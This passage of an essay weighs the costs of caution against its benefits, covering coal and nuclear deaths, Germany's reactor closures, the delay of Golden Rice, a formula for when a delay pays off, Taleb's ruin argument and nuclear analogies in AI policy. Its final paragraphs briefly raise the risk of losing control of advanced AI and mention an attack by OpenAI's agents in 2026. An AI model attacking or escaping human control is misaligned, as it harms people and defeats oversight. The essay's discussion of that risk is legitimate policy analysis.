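In *Response to comment on "Prevented mortality and greenhouse gas emissions"* (2013), Kharecha and Hansen replied to a critique by Sovacool and colleagues, denying that they had treated nuclear power as the only major replacement for fossil fuels or chosen the worst estimates for coal. The nuclear engineering site nuceng.ca also rates nuclear power as safer than coal, but describes the coal death rate, about 30 per terawatt-hour, as "unbelievably high" and attributes it to an assumption that no level of air pollution is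 safe. Most of Chernobyl's projected deaths depend on the same kind of assumption about radiation, so rejecting it for coal while accepting it for reactors would require a justification.

The 1.84 million figure is for lives saved by the reactors that countries built. Estimating how many lives were lost because of fear would also require an estimate of how many more reactors countries would have built without it. If fear prevented additional nuclear generation equal to a fifth of the actual total, for instance, and coal replaced it, about 370,000 lives would have been lost. Nobody knows the true fraction, because expense also limited construction, and safety rules were only part of the reason reactors were expensive.

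### Germany's closed reactors

Germany offers more direct evidence, because it closed working reactors for political reasons. It had seventeen reactors at the time of the Fukushima meltdowns in 2011 and had shut ten of them by the end of 2017. In *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out*, Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha (2020) trained an algorithm on hourly data to predict how much each German power plant would have generated with and without the closures. Coal plants and imports replaced most of the lost electricity.

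The three economists put the cost at $12 billion a year, over 70 percent of it from deaths caused by air pollution. Their abstract, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Nuclear Energy Saves Lives* (2020), estimated 1,100 extra deaths a year. At that rate, the closures would cause as many deaths in four to eight years as the official projections attribute to Chernobyl. Jarvis and colleagues (2022) lowered the cost in a revised version to between €3 billion and €8 billion a year, still mostly from air pollution. They concluded that the closures could look worthwhile only to someone who greatly overestimated the risk or cost of a nuclear accident.

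These figures depend on what would have happened if the reactors had stayed open. The closures could have kept coal burning higher than it would otherwise have been, even though German coal plants generated about as much electricity in 2017 as in 2010. Germany more than doubled its renewable capacity over those years, and with the reactors still running, much of that new electricity could have replaced coal. The best counterargument is that the closures encouraged Germany to build renewables faster. If so, these figures are too high, because the algorithm used to calculate them held the growth of renewables fixed.

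### The price of waiting for Golden Rice

Golden Rice is a GM rice that contains beta-carotene, which the body turns into vitamin A. A lack of the vitamin blinds between 250,000 and 500,000 children a year, and more than half of them die within a year of losing their sight. Wesseler and Zilberman (2014), in *The economic power of the Golden Rice opposition*, estimated that India lost about 1.4 million years of healthy life over a decade because the rice was delayed.

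They also estimated how serious the government's worries must have been to justify the delay. In their model, a government can approve the rice now or wait for more information about its drawbacks. Waiting is sensible if the drawbacks might be large and impossible to undo. Since the known benefits were large, India's delay made sense only if the government thought the drawbacks could cost at least $199 million a year. That figure includes any political trouble the government expected, so it doesn't measure how dangerous the rice is.

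The estimate of lost life assumes the rice would have been ready in 2002 if regulators had allowed it. Glenn Stone, an anthropologist, and the journalist Tom Philpott disputed this because the rice was still not on sale more than a decade later. Wesseler and Zilberman (2016), in *Golden Rice*, replied that they had relied on experienced breeders' expectations, and that regulation had slowed the breeding. Regulators approve each gene insertion separately, so breeders had to cross a single modified plant into many local varieties instead of trying several modified plants at once.

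Critics also argued that other remedies for vitamin A deficiency make the rice unnecessary. Wesseler and Zilberman answered that the deficiency remains common in South Asia and sub-Saharan Africa, and that the alternatives tend to be expensive. That seems a fair answer, but their estimate's starting date is a serious weakness. In their model, farmers adopt the rice gradually, so most of the benefit comes in the later years. If the rice had not been ready until 2007, the loss over the decade would have been less than half as large.

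### When a delay is worth its cost

These estimates count what caution cost, but a delay can be worthwhile even if it costs a lot. Suppose a regulator can approve a technology now or spend five years testing it, and the five years would lose benefits worth 50 (in any unit). If *p* is the probability that the technology is dangerous, *q* is the chance that testing would reveal the danger in time, and *H* is the harm it would do, the delay is worthwhile when:

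p × q × H > 50

In this invented example, the harm is 1,000 if people can withdraw the technology once something goes wrong, and 100,000 if they can't.

| Can people undo it? | Chance that testing reveals the danger | Delay is worthwhile if the probability of danger is above |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | 80% | 6% |
| Yes | 10% | 50% |
| No | 80% | 0.06% |
| No | 10% | 0.5% |

If 100 technologies each have a 1 percent chance of being dangerous and all of them are delayed, about 99 of the delays will be for false alarms. Suppose the delays cost 5,000 units in total. If the harm is irreversible and the tests are good, the delays prevent about 80,000 units of harm on average, far more than they cost. If people could undo the harm, the delays would prevent only about 800. A long list of false alarms can therefore result from either good or bad policy, depending on how much harm the real danger would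 have done.

The loss from waiting matters just as much. If it is ten times larger, as it might be for a crop that prevents blindness, each probability in the last column is also ten times larger. If testing can't reveal anything, a delay only postpones any harm from the technology.

### Taleb's argument from ruin

Some people think this kind of calculation is a mistake when the worst outcome is bad enough. Nassim Taleb, a former trader who writes about rare events, and four co-authors argued this in *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)* (2014). They call an outcome "ruin" if nobody can recover from it, as when a gambler loses everything or a species goes extinct.

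Their first reason is that small risks add up. An action with a 1 in 10,000 chance of ruin may seem reasonable each time, but after 10,000 times the chance of ruin is 63 percent, and after 50,000 it is over 99 percent. Their second reason is that ruin lasts forever, so they treat its harm as infinite. Any probability above zero multiplied by infinite harm is infinite, so no finite benefit can outweigh it. In the formula above, an infinite *H* would justify delay however small *p* was, provided that testing had some chance of finding the danger. Taleb and colleagues conclude that nobody should take such an action until scientists are nearly certain that it's safe.

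Taleb and his colleagues apply the precautionary principle to GM crops but not to nuclear power, at least on a small scale. They argue that a reactor accident can be terrible but damages only one region, and that scientists have studied the risks extensively, so ordinary cost-benefit analysis works. GM crops can breed with wild plants and spread, and billions of people eat them. A harmful plant from traditional breeding would probably die out locally, they argue, whereas farmers plant an engineered crop across whole continents within a few years. This reverses the usual expert view that GM food is the safer of the two. Taleb discloses that the nuclear industry's watchdog, formed after Three Mile Island, paid him for lecturing in 2011.

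A rule against anything that has even a tiny chance of causing ruin may forbid almost everything, including precautions. The philosopher Henk van den Belt, whom Wesseler and Zilberman quote, compares strong versions of the precautionary principle to Pascal's wager, which holds that even a small chance of an infinite reward makes it rational to live as if God exists. But a jealous Odin might also exist and punish people for worshipping God. Similarly, a new plant disease might one day threaten the world's food supply, and genetic modification might be the only quick way to stop it. If that is even slightly possible, banning GM crops also risks ruin, and strong versions of the principle can't settle whether to ban them because both choices could lead to infinite losses.

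Taleb and colleagues reply that their principle covers only harm that could spread through a whole system. It doesn't rule out crossing the road, which can kill the person crossing but not everyone else, or scratching your nose, since nature has survived trillions of such small disturbances. They blame hunger on bad economic and agricultural policies, and compare relying on GM crops to playing Russian roulette to escape poverty.

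That defence works against the silliest examples, but the argument then depends on which technologies could cause ruin. A gene can spread across a continent without doing much damage, and Taleb and colleagues don't explain in detail how a GM crop would cause an unrecoverable disaster. They would reply that the dangers of complex systems are often impossible to specify beforehand. But that reasoning would also seem to rule out large-scale use of many other new chemicals, medicines and foods.

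The argument that a good safety record proves little about the risk of ruin is partly right. Thirty years of GM crops without a catastrophe are evidence against a large yearly risk, but they can't rule out a yearly risk of 1 in 10,000.

Losing control of advanced AI fits their description of ruin better than GM maize does, though their paper isn't about AI. People who fear it expect it to be global and permanent, and have described how it could happen. Van den Belt's objection applies too, because advanced AI might help prevent some other catastrophe, so we have to compare probabilities, which the appeal to infinite harm was supposed to avoid.

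### The nuclear precedent in AI policy

Opponents of AI regulation often cite nuclear power as an example of too much caution. In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023), the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen claimed that the precautionary principle was invented to stop civilian nuclear power, and called this perhaps the most catastrophic mistake in Western society in his lifetime. The German closures support his view that fear of a technology can kill people.

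Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, draws nearly the opposite lesson in *Human Compatible* (2019). He argues that the accidents at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima greatly reduced the benefits people got from nuclear power, so an industry that neglects its risks may lose its benefits as well. The German case fits his argument too. Germany's government had extended the lives of its reactors only months before Fukushima and reversed that decision because of the accident.

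Others see nuclear regulation as a model. In 2023 Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever of OpenAI proposed an international authority for superintelligence, similar to the International Atomic Energy Agency, that could inspect the most advanced AI systems and require audits. The comparison is imperfect because the agency's inspectors mainly check that countries aren't diverting nuclear material to weapons. Uranium is also easier to track than software, although AI companies need large data centres that inspectors could find.

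Andreessen and Russell mostly describe different kinds of caution. After Three Mile Island, the United States put inspectors in its plants and kept most of its reactors running. After Fukushima, Germany closed reactors that had not had an accident. The United States lost much less electricity with its approach, and its operators had a chance to learn from their mistakes.

AI developers could learn in the same way only if their first serious accident is recoverable. Three Mile Island served as a warning while doing fairly little harm because the containment building held. The attack by OpenAI's agents in the summer of 2026 also did little damage, but nobody has yet built the equivalent of a containment building for a system more capable than its operators.
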